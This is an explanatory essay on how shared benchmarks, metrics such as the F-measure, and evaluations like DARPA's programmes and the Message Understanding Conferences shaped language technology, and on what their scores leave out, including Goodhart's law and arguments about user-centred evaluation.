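# How benchmarks and leaderboards shaped language technology, and what their scores leave out

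## What is a benchmark, and what can a score tell us?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of computing that builds systems to translate, transcribe or search human language, extract facts from it or answer questions about it. Since the late 1980s, researchers have compared these systems mainly by running them on the same test material, scoring the output by a fixed rule and ranking the systems by score. People outside the field use the results too. The overview *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* notes that the 2021 AI Index Report used scores on two well-known tests as a proxy for progress in NLP as a whole.

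A test of this kind is called a *benchmark*, meaning a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. The word comes from surveying, where it meant a horizontal mark in a stone structure that could support a levelling rod. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define test data and a scoring rule as a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as its common framework for comparing methods.

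### Ten questions and two systems

Suppose a research group wants to know how well computer systems answer questions about news reports. It writes ten questions about a report of a flood. These are the *test set*, the questions used to score the systems. Developers may use other questions, the training data, to build their systems, but they should not see these ten beforehand. People then write the correct answers, called *reference answers*. The group also needs a *metric*, a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. The simplest metric is the share of the ten questions on which the output matches the reference answer.

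If the group invites several laboratories to run their systems on the ten unseen questions, and scores them all the same way, it has organised a *shared task*. According to Raji and colleagues, the classic arrangement has public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who does the scoring. A *leaderboard* is a public list of the systems in order of score.

Each part involves decisions that the final score doesn't show. If the reference answer is "4 March" and a system's output is "Thursday", the group must decide whether that is right. *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor, 1992) describes a scheme that gives half credit for a partly correct answer. King (1993), in *Evaluation of MT software and methods*, found it hard to imagine a collection of reference answers for machine translation, because it is difficult to say what a "correct" translation is. Translation researchers later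 used reference translations anyway, with metrics such as BLEU that count the word sequences an output shares with them.

The ten questions are also only a sample of the task. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) separates a language task, which people describe in words ("answer questions about news reports"), from the dataset that exemplifies it. He asks for checks that the reference answers are correct and that the items represent the task well. A dataset that contains only pictures of giraffes, with accurate captions, exemplifies giraffe description, not image description in general. Similarly, ten questions about one flood don't represent question answering about news reports in general.

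### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Two hypothetical systems take the test. System A answers every question. System B answers only when its confidence is high and leaves the other questions blank.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 5 |
| Right answers | 6 | 4 |
| Right, where one sentence of the report holds the answer (6 questions) | 5 | 1 |
| Right, where the answer requires combining two sentences (4 questions) | 1 | 3 |

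*Recall* is the share of the expected items that a system found. *Precision* is the share of the items it produced that were right. For System B:

Recall = right answers ÷ expected answers = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

Precision = right answers ÷ answers produced = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

System A's precision and recall are equal, at 60%, because it produced as many answers as there were reference answers. In other tasks, a system can produce more or fewer. A system that extracts facts from a document, for example, may produce facts that match none of the reference answers, and each of these lowers its precision.

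The *F-measure* combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number. Chinchor takes the formula from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on information retrieval, the study of searching document collections:

F = (β² + 1) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The evaluator chooses β, the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 the two count equally, and the formula reduces to their harmonic mean, 2PR ÷ (P + R). For System B this gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 53%, which is lower than System A's 60%.

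The ranking of the two systems depends on the choice of mean and of β. The ordinary average of System B's 40% and 80% is 60%, which would tie it with System A. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance, as Chinchor intended. In her example, a system with 50% on both measures beats one with 20% recall and 80% precision, although their ordinary averages are equal. If the evaluator makes recall half as important as precision (β = 0.5), System B rises to 67% and overtakes System A, which stays at 60%.

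### Why a ranking needs one number

System A leads on recall, and System B leads on precision. Two scores can rank a pair of systems only when one system is at least as good as the other on both. A complete ranking therefore needs a rule that reduces each system's scores to a single value. Chinchor explains that the F-measure was adopted because recall and precision are often equally important yet trade off against each other, which makes systems hard to rank. In *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* (1993), a review of a series of shared tasks in extracting facts from text, Sundheim and Chinchor likewise write that evaluators compute the overall metric primarily to rank systems.

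The same review reports that, in those evaluations, systems with higher recall usually had higher precision too. This is compatible with the trade-off between the two, because adjusting one system to produce more answers tends to raise recall and lower precision, while a better system can improve both. When one system is better on both measures, any reasonable formula will rank it first, so the formula decides the order only when systems have different strengths, as A and B do.

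An evaluator can leave part of that decision to the reader. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes DynaBench, a platform where users set their own weights for accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to produce their own leaderboard. The overview says a single score is also useful because it lets people compare systems at a glance and gives outsiders a clear entry point.

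Describing systems is still different from ranking them. The lower half of the table shows that System A does well when the answer is in one sentence and badly when it must combine two, while System B does the reverse. A developer who read A's wrong answers might find that it usually returned the first date in the report. Reading the answers in this way is *qualitative assessment*, which means judging a system by examining and describing its behaviour and errors, without reducing them to a score. It gives the developer a fault to fix, but it does not rank A above or below B.

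### From a score to a claim

If System A gives the reference answer to six of ten questions, that result is a fact about one system and one test. Someone may conclude from it that System A is better at answering questions about the news. *Validity* is the degree to which the score supports that claim. King pairs validity, which requires that a measure measure what it is supposed to, with reliability, which requires that it not give different results on different occasions.

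A test of ten questions is unreliable, whatever their content. A score of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so B could easily come out ahead on another ten questions of the same kind. With a thousand questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

Adding more questions to a benchmark would not make it more valid. King tells an anecdote about an evaluation in which people rated translations by humans and by machines. When the human translations were typed and the machine translations came off a line printer, the raters consistently preferred the human ones. When the organisers swapped the formats, the raters preferred the machine ones, even for the same translations. Their ratings were consistent but measured typography rather than translation quality. King warns that numbers can give such judgements "a spurious air of objectivity".

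Raji and colleagues apply the related idea of construct validity, which is how well a test's design relates to the claim researchers use it to make. The same test gives weaker support to a broader claim. Six right answers about a flood are some evidence of how well a system answers questions on flood reports, less evidence of how well it answers questions on news, and very little evidence of "language understanding".

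### Three purposes of evaluation

The claim that matters depends on who is asking. Sundheim and Chinchor sort evaluations by three purposes, which they take from Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh and Margaret King of the Geneva institute ISSCO. Thompson outlined these purposes at a machine translation workshop in November 1992.

*Progress evaluation* tests how far a system has advanced towards a desired state. Researchers and their funders need it to learn whether a year's work has improved the system. Hirschman and Thompson call it performance evaluation in *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing* (1998), and add that it typically compares successive versions of one system or rival implementations of the same technology. A single number suits this purpose well. If System A scored 45% last year and 60% this year on a large test of constant difficulty,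 its developers know they are making progress.

A prospective buyer or user instead needs to know whether a system will do a particular job, how well and at what cost. Finding this out is called *adequacy evaluation*. King stresses that it rarely means evaluating a system in isolation. A railway timetable system for the general public has radically different requirements from one for a clerk in the travel office, and a satisfactory translation system is of little use to a translation service whose staff refuse to use a keyboard. Hirschman and Thompson take consumer magazines as their model, since these compare products so that readers can choose for themselves, and need not name a single best one. A newspaper that wanted to answer readers' questions without human checking might well choose System B, second on the leaderboard, because a wrong answer would do it more harm than a blank. It would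 also want to know the price and the response time, which the score leaves out.

*Diagnostic evaluation* is used to find where a system fails and why. It is mainly for developers, but King points out that buyers also need it when they want to know which errors a change to the system's dictionary would fix. It typically uses a test suite, a set of inputs that each test one phenomenon. To test verbs like "give", King suggests a sentence as simple as "John gives Mary a book", in which nothing else is likely to go wrong.

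Material made for one purpose serves the others poorly. Hirschman and Thompson explain that a profile of results on a test suite is unlikely to help a buyer, because the suite may not reflect how often each phenomenon occurs in real use, and good coverage at one point and bad coverage at another do not by themselves show that a system is fit for a purpose. It is easier to mistake a progress score for a measure of adequacy, because progress scores are the ones that appear on leaderboards. Sundheim and Chinchor caution against this for their own evaluations, saying that the results do not translate directly into the requirements of any particular application, even one that strongly resembles the test.

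### Goodhart's law

In practice, the developers of A and B know the metric and want to do well on it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the auditing of British universities, contains the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

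Writers often use the law for any score that misleads, and so run together two different effects.

A score may leave out something that matters. The score on the ten questions doesn't measure how long a system takes to answer or whether a reader could tell its wrong answers from its right ones. These omissions are present from the day the group writes the test, even if no developer ever sees the leaderboard.

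A score may also stop measuring what it was meant to measure because people try to raise it. Suppose System A's developers notice that the group always takes its answers from the first paragraph of a report. They program the system to search only that paragraph, and its score on the next test rises from 60% to 90%. The test and the metric are the same as before, but because of the developers' change, a higher score is no longer a fair sign of better question answering.

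Schlangen suggests a check that helps tell the two apart. If a system has learned a task rather than just a dataset, it should also perform well on other data that exemplify the task in a different way. System A's gain would vanish on questions by writers with other habits, which would show that the score had stopped tracking the skill. If the gain carried over but users were still no better served, the score would more likely have omitted something they needed. The first problem calls for a new test, and the second for an additional measure. The problems can also reinforce each other, since pressure to raise a score draws effort away from whatever it leaves out. Hirschman and Thompson mention systems that gain accuracy by giving up real-time response.

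Manheim and Garrabrant's classification supports the separation. In the cases they call causal and adversarial, somebody's action changes the relation between the measure and the goal. The case they call regressional requires no such action. The score equals true quality plus random error, so picking the highest scorer also selects for lucky error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a system that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition that included it would be very broad. The objection is persuasive as regards the name, because Goodhart wrote about regularities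 that collapse under pressure, and the regressional effect occurs without any.

Aiming at a measure does not always spoil it to the same degree. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are not especially rare, the highest scores tend to reflect a large gap rather than success at the goal, and further optimisation can become counterproductive. When large gaps are very rare, a higher score can still indicate real improvement, even under heavy optimisation.

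## Why did language research turn from demonstrations to scored tests?

Before the mid-1980s, most language researchers had no common score for comparing systems. A group would build a system, show it working on a few examples, and trust colleagues and funders to recognise an advance. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 NLP researchers about the history of their field. One recalled that the performance metric in those days was "Oh my God it does that?" The community was small enough for this to work. People at conferences all knew one another and relied on acquaintance and reputation to decide whose results to believe.

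### The trouble with demonstrations

The people who build a demonstration also choose what goes into it. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM presented a program that translated a few Russian sentences into English. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the developers had built it to handle only a restricted set of sentences. Ten years later, larger systems translating general scientific text produced output that was harder to read than the 1954 samples. The 1954 audience could not have learned from the demonstration how the program would handle text its builders had not chosen.

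Speech researchers had a similar experience. In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) asked five groups to build demonstration systems for a simple speech recognition task and left the rest of the design open. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* describes the method behind one of these systems, HARPY, as brute force that fails once the vocabulary grows. On this account, HARPY brought the field no closer to automatic speech recognition.

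*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) adds that the way researchers raised money made matters worse. Each proposal promised more than the last, and at the end of each round the field declared the old problems solved and moved on to something more ambitious. In the late 1980s Kenneth Church was working on part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. People told him that this problem, like the rest of syntax, was already solved and that he should work on something harder. His 1988 talk on a tagger that actually worked got a surprisingly warm reception.

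Church also remembers less harmony than some of the interviewees do. Linguistics had rival schools, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others. Trust seems to have been stronger within schools than between them. When the schools disagreed, a funding agency that belonged to none of them had little basis for judging between them.

### Pierce's criticisms and the loss of funding

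The most damaging critic was John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In 1964 he became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated machine translation mainly as a practical service, because the agencies had funded it for that purpose. The committee found more translators looking for work than posts for them. According to Hutchins's summary of the report, documents took 109 days to go through the Air Force's translation system, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers also needed about twice as long for unedited machine output as for a good human translation, so human translation was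 cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. ALPAC concluded that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but finds faults in ALPAC's case against them. ALPAC unfairly compared the output of general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with the hand-picked sentences of the 1954 demonstration. It also put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million. Hutchins estimates that American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million, since the total included other kinds of work and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

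The committee's first recommendation was to support practical methods for evaluating translations. In a separate statement, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, with some of the work done on a large scale because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". Even so, substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years, though a few projects carried on into the 1970s. The report was only one cause, as Georgetown's project had received no funding since 1963.

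Pierce's second attack was a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" Liberman quotes it at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research. Pierce wrote that people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and sold their work with glamour and deceit. In his account, a typical researcher builds an elaborate system that does very little or "flops in an obscure way", and nobody learns anything clear from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce also thought that a general dictation machine would need the intelligence and language knowledge of a native speaker.

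Liberman thinks the letter did even more harm than ALPAC. For about a decade after 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM worked on general dictation, but most other American researchers either left the field or stuck to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one known speaker.

Pierce had argued that engineers should wait for better science and that their projects taught them nothing. Later events count against the advice to wait. In 2010, Liberman wrote that speech recognition and machine translation were quite workable in many applications, thanks to decades of small improvements and without any major breakthrough. But Pierce's complaint that engineers learned nothing usable from failed systems was fair, and scored tests offered a remedy.

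### Earlier scored tests

Researchers in two neighbouring fields had already found that remedy. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces one case to Pierce's own Bell Laboratories. Around 1960, laboratories trying to make computers read handwriting each tested their methods on their own samples. Two Bell researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for a method they invented, but it scored 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on the new data.

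The new characters may have been harder to read, so the gap does not prove that the original figure was false. But it shows that an accuracy figure meant little without the data behind it. Bledsoe later developed his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented separation of training data from test data. Highleyman mailed copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, although he called the data an incomplete and temporary standard.

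Specialists in information retrieval had also used shared tests since the 1960s. Church and Hestness write that these tests usually consisted of a library of documents, a set of queries, and people's judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. Reviewers rated a paper highly if it reported good numbers, whatever school it came from. Information retrieval was also a small field, in which almost everyone had studied under one of two people or one of their students. Since this small field used shared tests, the size of the language community does not fully explain why it relied on demonstrations.

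In speech research, the example to follow was Jelinek's group at IBM, which compared algorithms on stable training and test sets using a fixed metric that a computer could calculate. Liberman calls this a nearly "glamour- and deceit-proof" way to answer Pierce's criticism.

### Wayne and the common task method

Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA in 1986 and built it around this idea. Research groups now competed as well as algorithms. Church and Hestness believe no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Sceptics in government still objected that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, echoing a comparison in Pierce's letter. Researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in first grade.

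The "common task method", as it was later called, had five main parts. Each addressed one problem for funders and another for researchers.

| Part | Problem for funders | Problem for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Projects made promises that nobody could check | Newcomers had to invent a problem before they could contribute |
| Shared training data | Several groups needed money to collect the same material | Few groups could afford enough data, and differences in data hid differences in method |
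| A hidden test set | Developers could show only examples that suited their system | Developers could not tell whether a method had learned the task or just the examples |
| Automatic scoring | Experts disagreed about which systems were good | Judging output by hand was too slow to repeat after every change |
| A regular schedule | Progress was hard to follow from one year to the next | Groups seldom learned why a rival's system did better |

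The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral body, ran the tests, so funders did not have to rely on laboratories' own reports of their results.

Officials soon copied the speech programme for written text. In *Evaluation Driven Research*, Prange recalls planning the new programme, called TIPSTER, with other government researchers from 1989. They wanted tasks that were well beyond the systems of the time, but not so far beyond them that nobody would try, and that researchers could approach in more than one way. The metrics had to suit several audiences. Managers and intelligence analysts needed figures they could understand without knowing the technology, sponsors needed to track their return on investment, and researchers needed enough detail to adjust their algorithms. The same policy lay behind the Message Understanding Conferences and the air travel task ATIS.

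Prange also warned about officials choosing the wrong metric. He told the story of a man who drops his watch on one side of the road but looks for it under a street lamp on the other, because the light is better there. Whatever the organisers score will get most of the attention, and this does harm if the real problem lies elsewhere.

The method had unplanned benefits for its sponsors. Researchers who had complained about twice-yearly official tests began testing themselves every hour and keeping the changes that raised the score. Church and Hestness call this hill climbing. Some groups took part without DARPA money because they valued the meetings and the exchange of ideas. Liberman adds that steadily rising scores helped officials justify funding for decades, even when they had no successful product to show.

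The technology improved as well. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, an invited talk written some years before it went online in 2013, describes how speech recognition progressed from an artificial task with a 1,000-word vocabulary to reasonable accuracy on unrestricted dictation by the mid-1990s. It credits much of this to a series of government programmes that set increasingly hard tasks. It is difficult to say how much the scoring itself contributed, because no comparable programme had the money and computers without the tests. A summary of Liberman and Wayne's own article by AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also lists ambitious targets, strong multiyear funding, larger collections of data and much faster computers.

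### What researchers remember

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 people, for an average of 58 minutes each, between November 2022 and May 2023, just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. They recruited people of varied seniority and specialism, partly by asking participants to suggest others, then labelled recurring themes in the interviews. About 69% of the participants worked in universities and 31% in industry, mostly at North American institutions. All had at least three publications, so the sample leaves out people who gave up on the field early. With so few participants, the study can show what kinds of opinion exist but not how common they are.

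Senior researchers remembered the early DARPA grants as "patient money", which came without required deliverables or statements of work. One said the grants paid for crazy ideas that just might lead to a breakthrough, and credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year. Others named Wayne and another programme manager, J. Allen Sears. Both memories may be right. Wayne's programme began fifteen years before Tether took over, but the practice could have started in speech research and become a general condition of funding much later.

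Many interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing fast and statistical models were replacing hand-written rules. One said "the climb started" after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure. Some saw benchmarks as a substitute for the old personal networks, because researchers could no longer keep track of so many people's work through their contacts.

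Researchers disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some missed the old willingness to take risks and complained that ideas lost their funding if they did not score well at once. Others said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, or that the field had needed measurement to get rid of elegant methods that performed badly.

Neural networks are the main disputed case. Gururaja and colleagues report the complaint that the demand for immediate results held neural networks back until 2011. Church and Liberman (2021) take nearly the opposite view in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*. They report that researchers were slow to accept deep neural networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was any good, and that the later emphasis on shared benchmarks helped the networks win acceptance. The two accounts are compatible. When computers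 were slow and data scarce, neural networks could easily have scored worse than methods they would later beat, and a funder who looked only at that year's scores would have dropped them. Once the networks did work, a shared test made the result hard for sceptics to dismiss.

Interviewees agreed more about present conditions. Many still thought benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One said that a typical paper's immediate goal has to be to gain another 2% and get the bold entry in the results table. Interviewees felt that reviewers accept a higher score as a contribution in itself but want other kinds of work justified, which encourages researchers to look for tricks that raise the score instead of studying how their models work. Several described "pushing numbers" as low-status work that is still good for a career. One worried that everybody converges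 on a single approach and abandons the rest. The sociologists Koch and Peterson have since developed this concern into a thesis about research monoculture.

Interviewees also said that benchmarks are solved faster than they used to be. Researchers worked on part-of-speech tagging for about 20 years, but systems now "solve" a new benchmark within a few years or even months. When the interviewers asked what "solved" meant, most participants qualified the claim, saying that one can solve a dataset but rarely a problem. People in industry complained that most academic benchmarks are not real tasks. One participant proposed dropping a benchmark once a better score would no longer improve the world, even if scores could still rise.

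### Sparck Jones's objection

The complaint about real tasks is much older than these interviews. Karen Sparck Jones worked in information retrieval, the language field with the longest experience of scored tests. She argued in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) that the DARPA evaluations tested systems apart from the circumstances in which people use them. She distinguished a system from its *setup*, which is the system together with its users, data and surroundings. She reviewed six tasks and asked whether each had a core that researchers could sensibly test without reference to a setup.

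Speech recognition seems to have a clear standard of correctness, since a transcript can be checked against the speaker's words. The usual metric, word error rate, counts the words that a system inserts, leaves out or gets wrong. But few people want a transcript for its own sake. Someone searching a collection of recordings needs the system to catch the words relevant to the search, and an index normally discards word order and words like "the" and "of". In a dialogue about flights, a system that mishears part of a request can ask a follow-up question, and the traveller may still get the right answer in the same number of turns.

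Document retrieval raises a different difficulty, because scores can ignore overlap between documents. Suppose two systems return the same two relevant documents about laser printing at ranks 5 and 10, but in opposite orders. The systems score equally, but because the documents overlap, what a reader still needs from the one at rank 10 depends on what she has already learned from the one at rank 5.

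Sparck Jones thought the core was weakest in information extraction and summarising. In one of her examples, "Ruritanian Nativists" kidnap the Grandian ambassador and cite "Grandian delinquencies". A system has to record whether the victim was kidnapped for being a Grandian, a conspicuous Grandian or an official representative of Grandia. A reference answer has to give one of these reasons, but the right choice depends on how the record will be used, which the evaluations did not specify. Similarly, a long text has no single natural summary.

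She wanted to keep laboratory tests, which she thought had helped speech researchers converge on an effective general technology and considerably improve its performance. But she advised bringing in real users once a technology was reasonably solid, and she thought document retrieval had reached that point. Precision had plateaued at 30–40% at the output lengths people actually use, and even laborious manual work on the queries raised it only to about 50%, yet researchers were still pursuing small gains in average precision.

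A defender of the evaluations could point out that, as Sparck Jones admitted, testing with users is much harder. User studies are slow and expensive, and two groups can't easily repeat them under identical conditions. Nobody could run one every hour, so a programme that relied on them would have lost the rapid hill climbing that researchers valued. Some parts of a system, such as a program that analyses sentence structure, have no direct users, and Sparck Jones agreed that researchers must test these artificially. The defender could add that DARPA wanted to measure the technology's progress and had left its adequacy for later.

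This is a good defence of the tests as a way to manage research, but it gives weaker support to the claim that higher scores mean more useful systems. Church and Hestness, who favour evaluation, report that Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, saw a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and on the tasks that sponsors cared about. They blame the gap largely on the assumption that test data resemble training data, when users will bring material that did not exist during development. More varied test data could narrow the gap, but would not settle what a summary is for or which reason for a kidnapping belongs in the record.

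DARPA did move partway toward Sparck Jones's position. In its first large evaluation of automatic summaries, in the late 1990s, it also tested whether the summaries helped people with other work, such as judging whether a document was relevant to a search. She welcomed this as a concession, but thought the tasks demanded too little of the summaries and that the organisers had not fully recorded the conditions in which people used them.

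## What did the Message Understanding Conferences reward?

Sparck Jones's kidnapped ambassador could have come from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), seven evaluations that ran from 1987 to 1998. They focused mainly on *information extraction*, which means finding specified facts in texts and entering them in a database. Beth Sundheim, of a US Navy research centre in San Diego, ran them with DARPA's support. As Grishman and Sundheim explain in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, a group could attend a conference only if it submitted a system for evaluation.

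The first conference produced no scores. Six groups prepared their systems on ten short naval messages about ship sightings and engagements. At the meeting they ran them on two new messages and reported what they had to change to process them. *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman, 1993) describes the goal as a qualitative evaluation. Each group designed its own output format, so nobody could compare the results directly. The participants then asked for a common task and a procedure for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also needed to reassure themselves and their programme managers that the technology was advancing, according to *A Performance Evaluation of Text Analysis Technologies* (Lehnert and Sundheim, 1991).

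MUC-2 introduced the *template*, a form with a *slot* for each fact a system had to find. The final test contained only five messages, and the eight groups each scored their own output by hand, using varying standards. In *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, Sundheim (1991) thought it unwise to publicise those scores.

MUC-3 moved to news reports of terrorism in Latin America. Fifteen groups had 1,300 reports for training, and the official test used another 100. A scoring program compared each system's templates with the reference answers, and a person judged only the mismatches. The templates grew over the next two years.

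| Conference | Subject | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-2 (1989) | Naval incidents | 10 |
| MUC-3 (1991) | Terrorism in Latin America | 18 |
| MUC-4 (1992) | Terrorism in Latin America | 24 |
| MUC-5 (1993) | International joint ventures | 47 |

Besides joint ventures, MUC-5 had a task on microchip manufacture, and both tasks came in English and Japanese. The joint-venture template linked 11 kinds of record, and its instructions ran to more than 40 pages. In one article, about a golf-club company in Taiwan, two partners own 75% and 15% and a third owns "the remainder". A system had to calculate the third partner's 10% share and add a two-digit industry code for golf clubs.

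### The kidnapping report

One of the MUC-3 reports, from Colombian television in April 1990, describes the kidnapping of a senator, Federico Estrada Velez. As he waited at a traffic light in western Medellín, three heavily armed men forced him out of his car and into a blue Renault. A group called the Extraditables later claimed responsibility by telephone. Sundheim prints the report with its reference answers, which fill ten of the 18 slots.

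| Slot | Reference answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 April 1990 |
| Type of incident | Kidnapping |
| Category of incident | Terrorist act |
| Individual perpetrators | "Three heavily armed men" |
| Perpetrating organisation | "The Extraditables" |
| Confidence about the organisation | Claimed or admitted |
| Human target | "Federico Estrada Velez" ("Liberal senator") |
| Number of human targets | 1 |
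| Type of human target | Government official, or political figure |
| Location | Colombia: Medellín (city) |

One of the other eight slots holds the template's number. The remaining seven, for details such as damaged property and weapons, are blank because either they don't apply to a kidnapping or the report doesn't contain the information.

Suppose a system should fill ten slots, not counting the one that numbers the template. It fills seven correctly, leaves the organisation and confidence slots blank, and gives the location only as "Colombia", which is partly right and earns half a point. Its recall is 7.5 out of the 10 slots it should have filled, or 75%, and its precision is 7.5 out of the 8 it did fill, or 94%.

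Every entry had the same weight. The system would earn as much for the senator's name as for the number of victims, which is obvious once it has found the name. Chinchor and colleagues acknowledge that the measures treat all errors as equally serious, and that some applications may be better served by giving certain entries more weight.

The template has no place for much of the report. The Extraditables announced that they would release the senator with a new message for the government. The kidnapping took place 100 metres from a police post, and the senator had left home without bodyguards. According to the last paragraph, he had rejected talks between the government and the drug traffickers a week earlier. Most readers would suspect that this was why he was kidnapped, although the report does not state a motive. A system that made this connection would score no higher than one that ignored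 the last paragraph.

Extraction leaves things out because a database has to have fixed fields. This also made scoring feasible, since people can agree more easily on a date than on a motive. But a political analyst would probably want to know about the rejected talks, and the police would want to know about the blue Renault. The score measured how well a system found the facts the organisers had chosen, which is a narrower skill than understanding the message.

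A system also had to decide whether an incident was relevant. About half of the test reports contained no relevant incidents. Attacks on the police were classed as guerrilla warfare, which was excluded, so a report on bombings in Medellín required templates for the restaurant and the bank but not for the police station. A system that analysed a relevant incident correctly but made one mistake in applying these rules lost credit for the whole incident. Some of the rules were close to arbitrary. In *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, Sundheim (1992) describes an attack on a naval attaché, which was relevant if the victim was a diplomat but not if he was active military.

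### From several measures to one ranking

MUC-3 reported recall and precision for each slot and for the task as a whole. It also reported *overgeneration*, the share of a system's entries that had no counterpart in the reference answers. Chinchor (1991), in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, accepted that summary measures lose many details of performance, but thought their value for comparing systems and tracking progress should outweigh the loss. She added that a single overall measure might be possible once the roles of recall and precision were clearer.

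The organisers introduced the F-measure, which combines recall and precision into a single score, for MUC-4 in 1992. Until then, Sundheim explains, they had no scientific grounds for ranking a system with balanced scores above one with lower recall and higher precision. According to Chinchor, the MUC-4 score reports gave the F-measure under three weightings of recall and precision.

The organisers also tested which differences might be due to luck. For each pair of MUC-3 systems, Chinchor and colleagues randomly swapped the two systems' results on individual reports 9,999 times and counted how often the shuffled results differed by as much as the real ones. Under a strict threshold, one system was reliably better on both recall and precision in only 25 of the 105 pairs. For many of the other pairs, the order would have depended on the formula or on chance.

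Under MUC-3's official scoring, a system that missed an incident lost credit for every slot in the template, while one that produced a superfluous template lost credit in only one slot, however many it had filled. Sundheim writes that this implicitly encouraged developers to pursue recall even if their systems overgenerated. MUC-4's official score penalised both errors in full.

Eleven of the MUC-4 systems had also taken part in MUC-3, and Sundheim compared their results from the two years. Their average precision rose by 11 percentage points under the new official scoring, but by only 2 under the old method. She infers that the new official score led developers to work hard to reduce overgeneration. Average recall also rose, by 8 points, so the systems as a group had not improved simply by answering less. In this case, aiming at the score probably helped users too, since false entries make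 a database less useful.

### Human performance and the cost of an entry

The best MUC-5 system reached 57% recall and 64% precision overall, according to Grishman and Sundheim, but 73% and 74% on the four core types of record. The overall scores therefore depended heavily on how much fine detail the organisers included in the template.

People did considerably better, but were far from perfect. Sundheim and Chinchor report a study in which four analysts independently filled in 20 templates from English-language texts about joint ventures. A fifth analyst prepared the reference answers, partly from their work, which may have raised their scores. The best of the four reached 82% recall and 84% precision. About half of the disagreement among the analysts came from human error, such as misreading or mistyping. The rest came from gaps in the instructions, legitimate differences of interpretation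 and faults in the software. To score 100%, a system would therefore have had to match one analyst's choices even where another could reasonably have chosen differently.

The scores did not show how much work went into each system. The median preparation time for MUC-3 was 10 to 11 person-months, including work on tools that the groups could reuse. Most MUC-5 participants spent six months on the task, and the contractors in DARPA's TIPSTER programme spent considerably longer. Grishman and Sundheim ask whether many applications could justify half a year's work by one or more developers. Much of the MUC-5 work applied only to that evaluation's subjects, joint ventures and microchips.

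Chinchor and colleagues thought that the work of preparing a system for a new subject might hold back practical use more than limited recall would. Neither recall nor precision measures that work. In MUC-3, a system that took three person-months to prepare and relied heavily on automatic learning scored well below the best systems. A buyer with a new subject every month might still have found its method attractive, but the official results did not reward short preparation times.

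### The organisers' own criticisms

By 1993, Sundheim and Chinchor had concluded that the results served researchers and developers well and "the others not so well". Systems worked without human help in the tests, but an agency might have staff correct the output. The organisers had designed the overall metric around what they presumed buyers of the technology wanted, but some buyers preferred a plain error rate, the number wrong divided by the total possible.

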